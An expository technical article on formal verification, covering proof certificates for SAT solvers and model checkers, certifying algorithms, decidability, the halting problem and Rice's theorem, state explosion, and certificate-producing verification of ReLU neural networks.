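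A computer can check the division of 1 to 7,824 in a second. The proof for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes. Finding it took 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking it took about 16,000. The proof was still 14 terabytes after compression, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and then check it. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as heaps of random information that give no direct understanding, so a valid certificate can show that a theorem is true without helping mathematicians understand why.

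*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the exercise with a formally verified checker. This checker needed a more detailed log, which filled 389 terabytes. Solving took 508 days of processor time and checking took 2,608, although the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. A certificate can therefore be worth having even if it takes longer to check than to find, because the checker is much easier to trust than the solver.

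### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

Certificates are also useful well outside verification. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, an easily checked proof that no bug has affected that output. Given an input *x*, the algorithm returns an output *y* and a certificate *w*, and a checker accepts or rejects the three together. Mehlhorn and his co-author Näher adopted this as a design principle after finding a bug in their own software library, in the code that tests whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines.

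Their first example is deciding whether one can colour the points of a graph red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. The certificate is the colouring if one exists, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Such a loop rules out a colouring because the colours would have to alternate around it, which would give the first and last points the same colour even though a line joins them. The algorithm colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red, and so on, recording which point each colour came from. If a line then joins two points of the same colour, the algorithm follows the records back from both ends to find an odd loop.

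The theorem that every graph without a valid colouring contains such a loop guarantees that the algorithm always has something to return, but a user doesn't need to know the theorem to be convinced by the loop. For this reason McConnell and colleagues recommend certificates even for algorithms too complicated for the user to understand. A complicated solver can produce them, and so can an AI system that writes machine-checked proofs. A certifying program also tests itself on every input it receives, whereas ordinary tests need inputs with known answers.

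McConnell and colleagues show that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can in principle supply certificates without a significant slowdown. But the construction is artificial, and it requires the proof that certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. Finding a natural certificate for a given problem still takes ingenuity.

*Proof-carrying code* applies the idea to software from untrusted sources. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered the kernel, the core of an operating system, which may have to run such software. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. If the proof is valid for the code that arrives, that code obeys the policy, no matter who wrote it or whether someone changed it on the way.

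Necula and Lee tested this with packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. The filters then ran at full speed with no further safety checks, and were faster than filters made safe by three other methods. The main difficulty was producing the proofs, which was the supplier's job.

### What the user must still trust

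With a valid certificate, the user still has to trust the checker, the specification and the translation of the system into logic.

The checker is the easiest of the three to deal with because it is small. A checker for a solver's refutation log can be proved correct, and SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) offers entrants a choice of three checking pipelines with formally verified checkers. Trusting such a checker still means trusting the proof assistant that checked its proof, and the compiler, operating system and processor used to build and run it. The checker for hardware certificates, Certifaiger, is not yet fully verified. It relies on an ordinary satisfiability solver, and Froleyks and colleagues name a fully verified checker as a goal.

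A checker cannot determine whether the specification matches what the user needed. For example, evenness is a valid certificate for a broken counter that stays at 0 as well as for the working one.

Mistakes in the translation are more dangerous. Suppose someone forgets the carry when encoding the counter and writes *a*′ = *a* instead of *a*′ = *a* ⊕ *b*. The encoded counter then alternates between 0 and 2. The condition "*a* is 0" is true at the start, every encoded step preserves it, and it excludes 6, whose bits are 110. The checker correctly accepts it as a certificate that the encoded counter never equals 6, but the real counter reaches 6 after three steps. Running the trace on the real system would expose a false NO, but a false YES comes with no trace to run.

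One remedy is to keep the translation short enough to read. The program that encoded the Pythagorean triples problem has 19 lines of C. Even so, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* states its result on the condition that the encoding is correct.

### Evidence in the competitions

Verification competitions now require certificates, which were once only a research topic, and their results are good evidence of how well certificates work. Satisfiability solvers were the first to face this requirement. According to Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, the SAT Competition made proofs mandatory in its main track in 2016. The current rules, in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, still require evidence there for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers, and a separate track accepts solvers with techniques that can't yet produce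 it. The parallel track requires evidence only for "satisfiable". According to KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a parallel solver that checked its proofs as it ran did significantly worse in that track than one that didn't, but gave extremely high confidence in its results. The two versions also used different underlying solvers, so proof checking may not account for the whole difference.

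Hardware model checkers followed in 2024. Froleyks and colleagues found that checking all the evidence added 34% to the total running time of the winner, rIC3, and that replaying traces accounted for only 2% of this extra time. Even with the checks included, rIC3 beat ABC, which had won the previous competition and produces no certificates. Of 1,536 pieces of evidence, 44 were invalid (23 traces and 21 certificates meant to show that a property holds). Eight of the invalid traces were meant to show violations in circuits that other entrants had proved safe. Before the competition, the organizers had tested the entrants on large numbers of random circuits, and at first every entrant produced invalid evidence.

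Under the rules of the next edition, HWMCC (2025), an answer counts only if its evidence passes the check. That edition also reintroduced a track for liveness properties. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner report that entrants in this track had to provide evidence for a NO, but evidence for a YES was optional.

Beyer and Strejček report that SV-COMP 2026 collected 229,118 pieces of evidence from verifiers of C programs. The programs that check this evidence get 90 seconds of processor time for a NO and 5 minutes for a YES. The organizers lowered the limit for a YES from 15 minutes to encourage certificates that are much easier to check than the original problem is to solve.

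No suitable certificate format exists yet for memory safety, or for SV-COMP's categories of programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or complex data structures. In these cases, a verifier that answers YES without a certificate still earns full points if the organizers expect that answer. SV-COMP (2026) made certificates for termination and for multithreaded programs optional in 2026 and will require them from 2027.

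The overall winner, UAutomizer, earned points on 16,550 of the 36,402 tasks. It gave another 736 correct answers for which nobody could confirm the required evidence, as well as seven false alarms and three wrong proofs. Confirmation often fails partly because the certificate typically lists loop invariants, and the checker itself has to prove that they hold in a real C program, which requires much of the machinery of a verifier. The three best checkers, UAutomizer, CPAchecker and Goblint, also compete as verifiers. UAutomizer ranked first among checkers, deciding 74,061 of 105,754 certificates and wrongly accepting 11, although the organizers often had to settle which certificates were valid by a vote among checkers. Certificates for software are therefore a useful second opinion, but the user still has to trust more than a small program.

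### Why a YES can need longer evidence

Complexity theory gives a reason why evidence for a YES tends to be longer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the evidence's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. "Does this formula have a solution?" is in NP because a solution is the evidence. coNP is the class where every "no" has such evidence. "Does this formula have no solution?" is in coNP because a solution proves that the answer is "no".

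When a verifier answers YES, the corresponding formula has no solution. If every such formula had a short, quickly checkable certificate in some format, NP and coNP would be the same class, which complexity theorists generally don't expect. In *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) note that unless the two classes are equal, certificates have exponential size in the worst case. They add that the largest ones at recent SAT Competitions are approaching a terabyte. Certificates this large are a problem for someone who sends a formula from a laptop to a powerful server and wants to check the reply. One proposal is to replace the certificate with an interactive proof, in which the laptop sends the server random challenges and would very probably detect a false answer.

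The worst case is often not the one that matters. "*x* is even" is a tiny certificate, and graph colouring with two colours has short evidence for both answers. When runs are long, a certificate can even be shorter than a counterexample. For example, a 64-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 at each step violates the property that it never reaches its largest value. The only error trace has 2⁶⁴ states, and replaying it at a billion steps per second would take more than 500 years. If the counter adds 2 instead, the property holds because the largest value is odd, and "*x* is even" certifies it in one line.

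A NO is therefore most reliably easier to check than a YES when every possible violation is short, as is the case for neural networks with a fixed number of inputs. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, while a YES requires a certificate, for example one built from linear arithmetic, that may be exponentially larger than the network.

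## What a decision procedure requires

The verifiers described so far can fail to answer, either because a search runs out of time or because the verifier cannot find an inductive invariant. A *decision procedure* is an algorithm that halts with the right answer on every problem in a stated class. For example, trying every combination of values decides whether a formula with true-or-false variables has a solution. A program that solves most such formulas quickly but runs forever on a few is not a decision procedure.

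Sifakis, in the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, divides automatic verification into three tasks: specifying the requirements, building a faithful model of the system, and developing algorithms that scale to large systems and explain failures. The third task combines several demands. With these separated, a decision procedure that settles a question about a real system, and lets others check the answer, has five requirements:

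1. An exact model of the system, from which every possible step follows.
2. An exact property, so that each run or set of runs either satisfies it or doesn't.
3. A class of problems on which the algorithm always halts with the right answer.
4. An affordable cost in time and memory.
5. Evidence short enough to check.

Meeting some of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the others. In 2009, according to Sifakis, engineers still validated even a node of a wireless sensor network by testing prototypes or improvising simulations, because nobody knew how to model hardware and software together in enough detail. There was also no rigorous language for requirements such as privacy. Evidence is a separate requirement because an algorithm can be correct and still print only YES. A complete log of its work would be evidence, but checking the log might take as long as running the algorithm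 again.

### Why finite systems are decidable

For a finite system, the verifier can build a set of states in rounds until the set stops changing. On the counter, for example, a backward search from 5 adds 3, then 1, then 7, and finds nothing new after that. The starting state 0 is not in the set, so the counter never equals 5.

Every round except the last adds at least one state, so a system with *n* states needs at most *n* rounds. Clarke and colleagues use the same reasoning for liveness. To find the states from which a run must eventually reach a target, the verifier starts with the set of target states and repeatedly adds any state whose steps all lead into the set.

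This guarantee disappears if the counter no longer wraps around at 8 and can hold any integer. A search forward from 0 finds 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and a search backward from 5 finds 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on, so neither ends. The counter still never equals 5, and "*x* is even" still proves it.

### Deciding questions about infinitely many states

A single formula can describe infinitely many states. A verifier can use such formulas reliably if they belong to a *decidable theory*, a logical language with a decision procedure that determines whether any given sentence in it is true. One example is *linear real arithmetic*. In Bollig's definition, its formulas can multiply a real variable by a fixed fraction, add such terms, compare the results with ≤, and combine the comparisons with "not", "or" and "there exists". These can also express "and" and "for all". The language includes 3*x* + 0.5*y*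 ≤ 7 but not *x* · *y* ≤ 7, because its formulas cannot multiply two variables.

Suppose a tank starts with any amount of water from 0 to 2 litres. Every minute half of the water drains out, and then someone adds a litre. To prove that the tank never holds more than 3 litres, a verifier can use the invariant 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 2. The check that every step preserves it is one sentence of linear real arithmetic:

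∀*x* (0 ≤ *x* ∧ *x* ≤ 2 → 0 ≤ 0.5*x* + 1 ∧ 0.5*x* + 1 ≤ 2).

This sentence is true because if an amount is at most 2, then half of it plus 1 is also at most 2. The sentence covers infinitely many starting amounts, so a search could not try them all one by one.

Bollig proves that linear real arithmetic is decidable by converting each formula into a finite machine called a *Büchi automaton*. The machine reads an infinite string of symbols and accepts it if some run passes through marked states infinitely often. Real numbers are written in binary, so 6.5 is 110.1000… If a formula has several variables, their expansions are stacked with the binary points aligned, and the machine reads one column at a time.

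Addition needs only a finite memory, because the machine just has to track the carry. It reads from the left, so it guesses whether a carry will arrive from the right and then checks the guess against the next column. In binary, 6.5 can be written as either 110.1 or 110.0111…, just as 1 can be written as 0.999… in decimal. The machine for equality therefore has to accept both expansions as the same number.

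The construction builds machines for larger formulas from the machines for their parts. For "or", it combines two machines into one that accepts whatever either accepts. For "not", it builds a machine that accepts the valid strings the old one rejects. For "there exists *x*", it deletes the row of digits for *x*, and the new machine accepts if some choice of those digits would make the old one accept. The sentence is true exactly when the final machine accepts some string, which happens when it can reach a loop that contains a marked state. The search for such a loop is finite, even though the sentence is about infinitely many numbers.

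Small changes to the language can make a large difference to whether its sentences are decidable. Bollig gives these results:

| Numbers | Operations | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Addition | Yes |
| Real | Addition and multiplication | Yes, in doubly exponential time |
| Natural | Addition | Yes |
| Natural | Addition and multiplication | No |
| Real | Addition, multiplication and the exponential function | Unknown |

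Multiplication causes more trouble for natural numbers than for real numbers because one natural number can encode an entire run of a program, and addition and multiplication are enough to describe the encoding. Formulas about real numbers with these two operations cannot single out the whole numbers, so they can't use this encoding. The last row matters for transformers because softmax uses the exponential function.

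If a theory is decidable, an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence in it is true. A single sentence can cover all runs of the tank up to ten minutes, but to cover runs of any length, someone must first find an invariant. Decidability guarantees only that the verifier can check that invariant.

### The halting problem

No decision procedure can exist for programs in general, even for a property as simple as whether a program eventually stops. Determining this for any program and input is called the *halting problem*. Strachey (1965) published a short proof that the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. He recalled that Alan Turing had explained a proof to him in 1953.

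Suppose there were a program *T* that takes any program *R*, always halts, and returns "true" if *R* would stop and "false" if it would run forever. One could then write this program:

```
program P:
    if T(P) is true, loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If *T* returns "true" for *P*, then *P* loops forever. If it returns "false", *P* stops. Either answer is wrong, so *T* cannot exist.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the more common version, in which the program doesn't have to refer to itself. A program *q* takes the text of a program *p* and uses the supposed decision procedure to check whether *p* would halt if given its own text. If the answer is yes, *q* runs forever, and if the answer is no, *q* halts. Running *q* on its own text gives the contradiction. This is called a *diagonal argument* because, in a table showing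 whether each program (row) halts on each input (column), *q* differs from every program *p* in the column for *p*'s own text, and these entries form the table's diagonal.

The argument also applies to real verifiers. For any verifier that tries to decide termination, it constructs a program *P* on which the verifier gives a wrong answer or no answer. If the verifier runs forever on *P*, then *P* waits forever for its answer, so we know that *P* never halts even though the verifier doesn't report it.

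Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with proving the halting problem undecidable, does not discuss halting, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the halting version in 1952, and Martin Davis gave the problem its name in print in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, partly because he proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The two problems are equally hard, since an algorithm for either would give one for the other. Turing's version is closer to verification, because "it never prints this symbol" is a safety property.

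This applies even to simple systems. Two variables that hold natural numbers, with instructions to add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero, are enough to simulate any program. Each instruction can be written as a simple linear formula, yet no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system ever reaches a given line of its program.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from halting to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns the function *f*ₚ that a program *p* computes, where *f*ₚ(*n*) is the output of *p* on input *n* and is undefined if *p* runs forever. Let *C* be any set of such functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Then no algorithm can determine, for every program *p*,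 whether *f*ₚ belongs to *C*.

For example, suppose *C* contains only the squaring function, and an algorithm could tell whether any given program computes squares. To test whether a program *a* halts on input *i*, one could write a second program that runs *a* on *i* and then returns the square of its own input. This second program computes squares exactly when *a* halts on *i*, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any set *C* that excludes the function that is undefined everywhere. If *C* includes that function, the argument applies to the functions outside *C* instead.

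The theorem covers only properties of the function that a program computes. "The program has fewer than 100 lines" is a property of its text, and anyone can check it by counting. "The program stops within 1,000 steps on input 7" is also decidable, because we can run the program for 1,000 steps and see whether it stops. Two programs can compute the same function and differ in length or speed, so neither property corresponds to a set *C*.

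Rice also proved that his theorem holds even when every program is guaranteed to halt on every input. His own version concerns the set of numbers that a program outputs over all its inputs. For example, one can write a program that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i* for up to *n* steps, and outputs 1 if *a* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it outputs 1 for some *n* exactly when *a* halts on *i*, so no algorithm can decide in general whether an always-halting program ever outputs 1. If *n* had a limit, an algorithm could try every value.

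### Why particular programs can still be verified

Both theorems concern algorithms that must work for every program. Rice remarked that there will be "special methods for particular functions". For instance, the argument from remainders proves that Euclid's algorithm always terminates, and automatic tools have proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return.

Undecidability does not apply to a single yes-or-no question. If the question is about one program and one input, either a second program that just prints YES or one that just prints NO answers it correctly. The difficulty is knowing which, and a proof can settle that. No general procedure can always find such a proof, but a given program may still have one.

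Programmers can also write programs that are easy to verify. If a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, every program in it terminates. A type checker rules out certain errors by rejecting every program that breaks its rules. Some rejected programs would have run without error, but programmers can rewrite them. In proof-carrying code, the supplier has to provide the proof, so the recipient needs only an algorithm that checks it. These approaches are much harder to apply to a finished system that wasn't designed for verification.

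### Searches that may never end

Some undecidable problems have an algorithm that works for one of the two answers. The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* distinguish a decision method, which always halts, from a *recognition method*, which returns "true" whenever that is the right answer but may otherwise run forever. A problem with a recognition method is *semi-decidable*.

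Finding violations of a safety property such as "the program never prints 5" is semi-decidable. A search can run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. Every violation happens after finitely many steps on some input, so the search eventually finds one if it exists. If the program is safe, the search never ends, and the user can never conclude that the property holds just because no violation has been found so far.

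Now suppose there were also a search that eventually found a proof for every safe program. Alternating between steps of both searches would be a decision procedure for safety properties, because one of the searches would always finish. No such procedure can exist. So for any certificate format whose checker always halts and never accepts a certificate for a faulty program, some safe programs have no certificate. Otherwise, trying every possible certificate in turn would eventually find a proof for every safe program.

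Every true safety property still has an inductive invariant, because the set of reachable states is one even when it is infinite. But for some programs, no inductive invariant can be described in a way that lets an always-halting checker carry out the three checks.

For termination, the roles of the two answers are reversed. Running a program on a given input until it halts confirms that it halts, but a claim that it never halts may have no proof in a given format. For "the program halts on every input", neither answer has a recognition method. Running the program can never cover all inputs, and a program that has run for a long time on one input may still be about to stop.

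### What tools give up

Most automatic verifiers deal with undecidable problems by giving up completeness. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 without limit, and the property to verify is that it never equals 5. A tool that tracks only the range of each variable can establish that the counter is never negative, but this doesn't exclude 5, so it answers UNKNOWN. A tool that tracks whether values are odd or even answers YES. The second tool fails on other programs, and by Rice's theorem no combination of such methods will handle every program.

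Another option is to give up full automation and ask a person for help. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, had a computer program prove that no program can solve the halting problem. They guided it by suggesting function definitions and stating intermediate lemmas. With such help, the machine doesn't have to find the whole proof itself, and the user doesn't have to trust the person's suggestions, because the machine checks them.

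Bounded model checking does not cover runs longer than its bound, but it can be very effective at finding errors. Clarke and colleagues report a circuit with 9,510 memory elements and 9,499 inputs, which produced a formula with 4 million variables and 12 million clauses. The solver found the shortest error trace, of length 37, in 69 seconds.

### Decidable but too expensive

Finite systems have decision procedures, but these are often too slow to use. A system with *n* on-off variables can have 2ⁿ states, so each added variable doubles the possible number. With 100 variables there can be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and examining them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. This growth is called the *state explosion problem*. Clarke worked on it for 27 years and regarded it as the major problem in model checking.

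Every real computer has limited memory and therefore a finite number of possible states. A deterministic program running on it without further input must either stop or return to an earlier state, so the halting problem for such machines is decidable. But a machine with a million on-off components has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so the decision procedure could take far too long to finish in practice.

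Decidable theories can be just as impractical. For real numbers with addition and multiplication, the known bound is doubly exponential. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰⁸ steps when *n* is 10. Linear real arithmetic takes much less computation when the only question is whether suitable numbers exist. Bollig notes that this problem is NP-complete, and solvers often handle it well in practice despite their exponential worst case.

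Better algorithms and faster computers can help with a problem that takes too much computation, but not with an undecidable one. One such improvement was to process huge sets of states at once. Another is to avoid checking every order of events that don't affect one another. If ten processes each perform one independent event, the events can happen in 3,628,800 orders and pass through 1,024 states. When the order doesn't matter to the property being checked, the verifier can follow a single order, which passes through only 11 states.

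These savings depend on regularities in the system. Clarke and colleagues explain that ordered binary decision diagrams, the data structure behind the first breakthrough, fail for the circuit that multiplies two *n*-bit numbers. The diagram for the middle bit of the product grows exponentially with *n*, whatever the order of the variables. They add that, according to complexity theory, no method can avoid the explosion in the worst case.

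An obvious alternative is to divide the system into parts, prove that each part behaves correctly as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions, and then prove that the other parts meet those assumptions. Sifakis reports that the results had fallen short of early expectations, because finding the right assumptions can take as much work as verifying the whole system. He expected more from methods for particular properties and designs, such as proving that components arranged in a ring never all wait for one another.

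## Neural networks with a fixed number of inputs

A *feed-forward* neural network takes a fixed number of inputs and passes them through a fixed sequence of layers. Each *neuron* multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. One of the most common activation functions is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU:

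ReLU(*b*) = max(*b*, 0).

A ReLU is *active* when *b* is positive, and outputs *b*. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs 0. Linear real arithmetic can express *f* = ReLU(*b*) as "either *b* ≥ 0 and *f* = *b*, or *b* ≤ 0 and *f* = 0". That theory is decidable, so an algorithm can settle any question about a ReLU network that the theory can express. The weights also provide an exact model of the network. The remaining challenges are keeping the computation feasible and producing evidence.

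Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂.

If *x*₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs the difference and *y* = *x*₁. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₂. The network therefore computes the larger of its two inputs. Bollig gives a version with three ReLUs that also works for negative inputs, and then a second network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33 and −0.1. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, but it is hard to tell what it computes in general. Trained networks usually look like this one, so reading their weights is not enough to verify them.

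### Verification queries

A *verification query* consists of an input region and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier determines whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. For the claim "*y* is at most 0.9", the region is all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and the forbidden outputs are those above 0.9. The input (1, 0) gives *y* = 1, so the answer to whether the claim holds is NO. The claim "*y* is at most 1" is true, but running the network on individual inputs cannot prove it, because the region contains infinitely many.

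Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. It consists of 45 networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid colliding with another. Each has 300 ReLUs, five inputs for the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. The engineers who designed the software supplied properties to check. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

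Few networks come with properties like that. Nobody can define exactly which pictures show a dog, so for image classifiers the usual property is *local robustness*, which requires that small changes to a given input make little difference to the output. For a network *f* and an input *x̂*, Cordeiro and colleagues write it as

∀*x*: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖ ≤ ε → ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̂*)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖ ‖ measures distance and ε and δ are small constants. For a classifier, the second half usually becomes "the label stays the same". A typical ε for images is 2/255, which lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

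A YES covers every altered version in the region around one picture, which is an astronomical number, but it doesn't cover a different picture of the same dog. Ideally the region would contain every realistic picture, but nobody has an exact definition of "realistic picture", so people check small regions around known examples.

The same approach works for text, with limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the safeNLP benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It includes a small network that recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's creators generated misspellings and paraphrases of each sentence and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. A YES means the small network classifies every point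 in the box correctly. A new paraphrase may still fall outside the box, and the query does not include the language model that produces the numbers.

### Bounds that are too loose

The way to attempt a proof with the least computation is to calculate the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. These ranges are called *interval bounds*. In the example, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1. The output *f* of the ReLU then lies between 0 and 1, so *y* = *f* + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2. This proves "*y* is at most 2", but the verifier returns UNKNOWN for "*y* is at most 1".

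Interval bounds lose the connection between *f* and *x*₂. They allow both to be 1 at once, although *f* can only be 1 if *x*₂ is 0. A better relaxation keeps some of this connection by using linear inequalities. When *b* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ runs from −1 to 1, the graph of the ReLU is a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest triangle that contains it is

*f* ≥ 0, *f* ≥ *b*, *f* ≤ (*b* + 1)/2.

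The last inequality gives *y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + *x*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. This bound is tighter than 2, but still not tight enough. The triangle allows *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 with *f* = 0.5 and *y* = 1.5, but the real network gives *y* = 1 for that input, so the counterexample is spurious, like the ones that come from grouping the states of a counter.

*Branch and bound* fixes this by splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls it the state of the art, because the relaxation is more precise on each part than on the whole. In the example, one split is enough. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the ReLU is *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *y* = *x*₁, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, the ReLU is 0, so *y* = *x*₂, which is also at most 1.

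### How the solver works

*Linear programming* finds values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, or establishes that there are none. It can also find the best such values, but verifiers often don't need that. The classic algorithm, *simplex*, keeps a set of values that satisfies all the equations and repeatedly adjusts them to bring each variable within its bounds. It stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when an equation makes that impossible for some variable.

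Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly, so the verifier treats the ReLUs separately:

1. It writes down the linear part of the query. For the example, this is *b* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *y* = *f* + *x*₂, the ranges of the variables, and the violation *y* > 1.
2. It runs simplex on this part. If there is no solution, the answer is YES.
3. If there is a solution, it checks whether *f* = ReLU(*b*) also holds for every ReLU. If so, the solution contains a real counterexample, and the answer is NO.
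4. Otherwise it picks a ReLU and creates two new problems, one with *b* ≥ 0 and *f* = *b*, the other with *b* ≤ 0 and *f* = 0. It then returns to step 2 for each of them.

For "*y* is at most 1", simplex might first find *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, *b* = 0, *f* = 1 and *y* = 2. These values satisfy every equation, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 1, so the verifier splits the problem in two. Neither new problem has a solution, so the answer is YES. For "*y* is at most 0.9", the active case has the solution *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, *b* = *f* = *y* = 1, which is the counterexample found earlier.

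This approach goes back to Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented in 2017 and tested on ACAS Xu. Its name combines "ReLU" and "simplex". Katz, Barrett and others followed it in 2019 with Marabou, which many of the experiments on certificates use.

The procedure always finishes if the verifier chooses its splits and simplex steps suitably, because each split permanently settles one ReLU. But *n* ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Verifiers are therefore designed to avoid splitting where possible. The main method is *bound tightening*, which derives narrower ranges for the variables and can show that a ReLU can only be in one phase.

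Suppose the query is about local robustness around the input (0.9, 0.2), with changes of up to 0.1. Then *x*₁ is at least 0.8 and *x*₂ is at most 0.3, so *b* is at least 0.5 and the ReLU is always active. The verifier can replace it with *f* = *b* and, without splitting, conclude that *y* = *x*₁, which stays between 0.8 and 1. Many ReLUs stay in a single phase over a small region, which is one reason local robustness is easier to verify than a property of all inputs. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), verifiers tighten the bounds again after each split to slow the growth of the search tree.

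The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network represents its function. A tool called Relusplitter turns a network whose ReLUs mostly stay in one phase into one that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify.

### Why no method is always fast

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, note that the problem is NP-complete even if all activation functions are ReLUs and the property only sets upper and lower bounds on inputs and outputs. One can see why by turning a logical formula into a network. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable of the formula, where 1 stands for true. The clause "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃" fails only when *x*₁ and *x*₃ are 0 and *x*₂ is 1, and for inputs of 0 and 1

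ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃)

is 1 in that case and 0 in every other. Adding up one such ReLU per clause counts the clauses that fail.

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the formula. To exclude them, a second output sums *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all the variables. This expression is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

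### A certificate for the example

When the verifier returns YES, its search forms a tree. Each branching point is a split on one ReLU, and each leaf is a linear problem with no solution. Isac and colleagues turn this tree into a certificate by attaching to each leaf a short piece of evidence that its linear problem has no solution. As far as they knew, no earlier neural network verifier could do this.

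The evidence comes from *Farkas' lemma*. Write *v* for the list of all variables, *A* · *v* = 0 for the equations, and *l* ≤ *v* ≤ *u* for the bounds. Then exactly one of the following is true:

- Some *v* satisfies the equations and the bounds.
- There is a list of multipliers *w*, one for each equation, such that *w* · *A* · *v* is negative for every *v* within the bounds.

If such multipliers exist, the problem has no solution. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a single equation with 0 on the right, but the left side is below 0 for all values within the bounds. Conversely, the lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the problem has no solution, and simplex can produce them as it runs.

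For the example, the equations are

(1) *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *b* = 0

(2) *f* + *x*₂ − *y* = 0

and in the active case also

(3) *b* − *f* = 0.

Bounds of this kind can't express *y* > 1 directly, so let the forbidden outputs be *y* ≥ 1 + *d*, where *d* is any positive number. The certificate has one split and two leaves:

| Case | Multipliers | Resulting equation | Largest value of its left side |
|---|---|---|---|
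| Inactive: *b* ≤ 0, *f* = 0 | 0 and 1 | *f* + *x*₂ − *y* = 0 | 0 + 1 − (1 + *d*) = −*d* |
| Active: *b* ≥ 0, *f* = *b* | 1, 1 and 1 | *x*₁ − *y* = 0 | 1 − (1 + *d*) = −*d* |

The checker finds the largest value by using the upper bound of each variable with a plus sign and the lower bound of each variable with a minus sign. Both results are negative, so neither case contains a violation. The same multipliers work however small *d* is, so *y* is never above 1.

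No multipliers would work before the split, because the values *x*₁ = *x*₂ = *f* = 1, *b* = 0 and *y* = 2 satisfy equations (1) and (2) and all the bounds. So the checker also has to confirm that the tree is sound, by comparing the root with the original query and checking that the two branches at every split are the two phases of a ReLU in the network. It never has to decide which ReLU to split on or search for multipliers.

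Some verifiers work with inequalities *A* · *v* ≤ *c* instead. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives three conditions for a checker to test using exact fractions: no multiplier is negative, the variables all cancel, and the combined right side is negative. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results then gives "0 is at most a negative number", which is impossible.

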